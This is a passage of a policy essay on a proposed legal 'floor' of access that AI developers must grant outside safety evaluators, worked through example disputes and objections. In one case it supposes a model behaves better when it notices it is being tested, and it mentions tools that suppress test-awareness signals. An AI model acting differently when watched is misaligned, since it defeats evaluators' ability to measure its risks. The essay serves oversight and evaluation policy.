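It could still do the job badly. Careless retraining can damage a model's knowledge while removing its refusals, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is. The evaluator could check for this by giving both versions harmless biology questions of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only version did much worse, the evaluator could complain to the office that it hadn't received a proper version of the model, though slight damage would be harder to prove.

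#### The evaluator needs something the list didn't foresee

Suppose the same evaluator suspects that the model behaves better when it notices it is being tested. The developer has an internal control that suppresses the signals associated with being tested, and the evaluator wants to use it. The floor does not include this access, so the evaluator requests it under paragraph 4.

The developer refuses on the fifth day, because the control would reveal how it studies its models. It must offer an alternative, so it proposes to run the evaluator's questions with the control switched on and return the answers. The evaluator objects that the developer would then see the test questions. The office has ten business days to choose between the two proposals or find a compromise, such as a supervised session in which the evaluator operates the control without seeing how it works. The dispute delays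 the evaluation by up to three weeks but doesn't shorten it. The 15 days of argument and 20 of testing would fit within the 120 days between evaluations in Massachusetts.

This works only because the evaluator knew about the control. The inventory should help with that, but a developer could leave the control out by calling it a product research tool. If an auditor later found records of staff using it to assess risk, they would show that the inventory was false. That is easier to prove than an unreasonable view of what was necessary, but the proof might come long after the model's release.

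#### The developer offers only an interface

In the third case, the developer limits evaluators to the customer interface, saying that thieves might steal the model. Much of this argument fails because the floor doesn't require any weights to leave the company. The developer can provide the helpful-only model and the full reasoning text through a private interface protected by hardware security keys and expiring logins, so it can't use the risk of theft to justify offering only the public version.

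The developer has a better argument if the evaluator also wants to read activations or fine-tune the model, since Hurel and colleagues associate reading and changing a model's internals with several high risks. But the developer still has to offer an alternative. The obvious one is a supervised terminal on the developer's premises, much like managed access at chemical weapons sites.

A determined developer could comply with every paragraph and still make the work very difficult. It might provide the terminal in one distant city, admit two people at a time, and close the room at four o'clock. Each condition could sound reasonable on its own. Paragraph 5 lets the office consider whether together they prevent the evaluator from finishing, but the evaluator would have to complain, and it might hesitate if the developer could hire someone else next time. The clause doesn't solve this problem,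 and a public body would probably have to choose or rotate evaluators.

### Objections to the clause

#### Would the floor become a ceiling?

Companies might treat the floor as the most they have to provide. Most of New York's hiring-software audits covered only the groups that the law named, although nothing stopped employers from testing for more. Paragraph 8 says that the floor doesn't limit the general duty, but that wording won't make a reluctant company give more access than the floor requires.

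The height of the floor probably matters more, because a low floor can leave evaluators with less access than no floor at all. In the earlier example, six developers give evaluators 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30 days, an average of about 13. A floor of 20 days would raise the average to about 22, and the average would still be 20 if the most generous developer then cut its 30 days to the minimum. With a floor of five days, the average would fall to five if every developer treated the minimum as enough.

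A high minimum is more wasteful when it requires something evaluators seldom need. Days of access and reasoning traces are useful in most evaluations, so lawmakers can set generous minimums for both. They should be more careful with white-box access. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators hadn't yet tried it on closed models, so there was little experience on which to base a sensible minimum.

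#### Can small evaluators keep the material safe?

Many evaluators couldn't protect a copy of a model's weights from a foreign intelligence agency, and they shouldn't have to. If the model stays on the developer's computers, a small evaluator needs to protect its login details, its test questions and the answers it collects. Those answers can be dangerous, especially if a helpful-only model has explained how to make something lethal. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing evaluators' security before they get access and having them adopt policies for storing and transferring transcripts.

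Technology may eventually make this easier. Brundage and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip where a test can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far the trials have involved only small systems that Anthropic didn't use in its products.

Security checks could still exclude good evaluators that can't afford them. Regular travel to a developer's office is also expensive for an organisation with ten staff. A government institute could reduce both costs by running a shared, secure facility for approved evaluators, although developers would then have to trust the facility as well as the people using it.

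#### Do legislatures know enough to write the list?

In 2024 Schuett and colleagues thought that legislators, regulators and standards bodies lacked the expertise to write detailed requirements for companies' safety policies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes the general dilemma that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

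This objection is strong against a law that prescribes tests or safety measures, but weaker against a floor for access. Legislators can ask several evaluators and auditors what access they needed last year and what companies refused, without knowing how to measure a model's knowledge of biology. Most items in the illustrative floor already appear in the EU code or in published evaluations. A mistake would also be easier to correct, because the office could change the list without a new act.

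However, the office would need expertise, and a legislature might create it without funding enough staff. Requiring written reasons and ten-day decisions would then achieve little, because nobody would have time to read the reasons or make the decisions. A legislature that expects to underfund its regulator should therefore put more of the access duty into the floor, where outsiders can recognise a refusal themselves.
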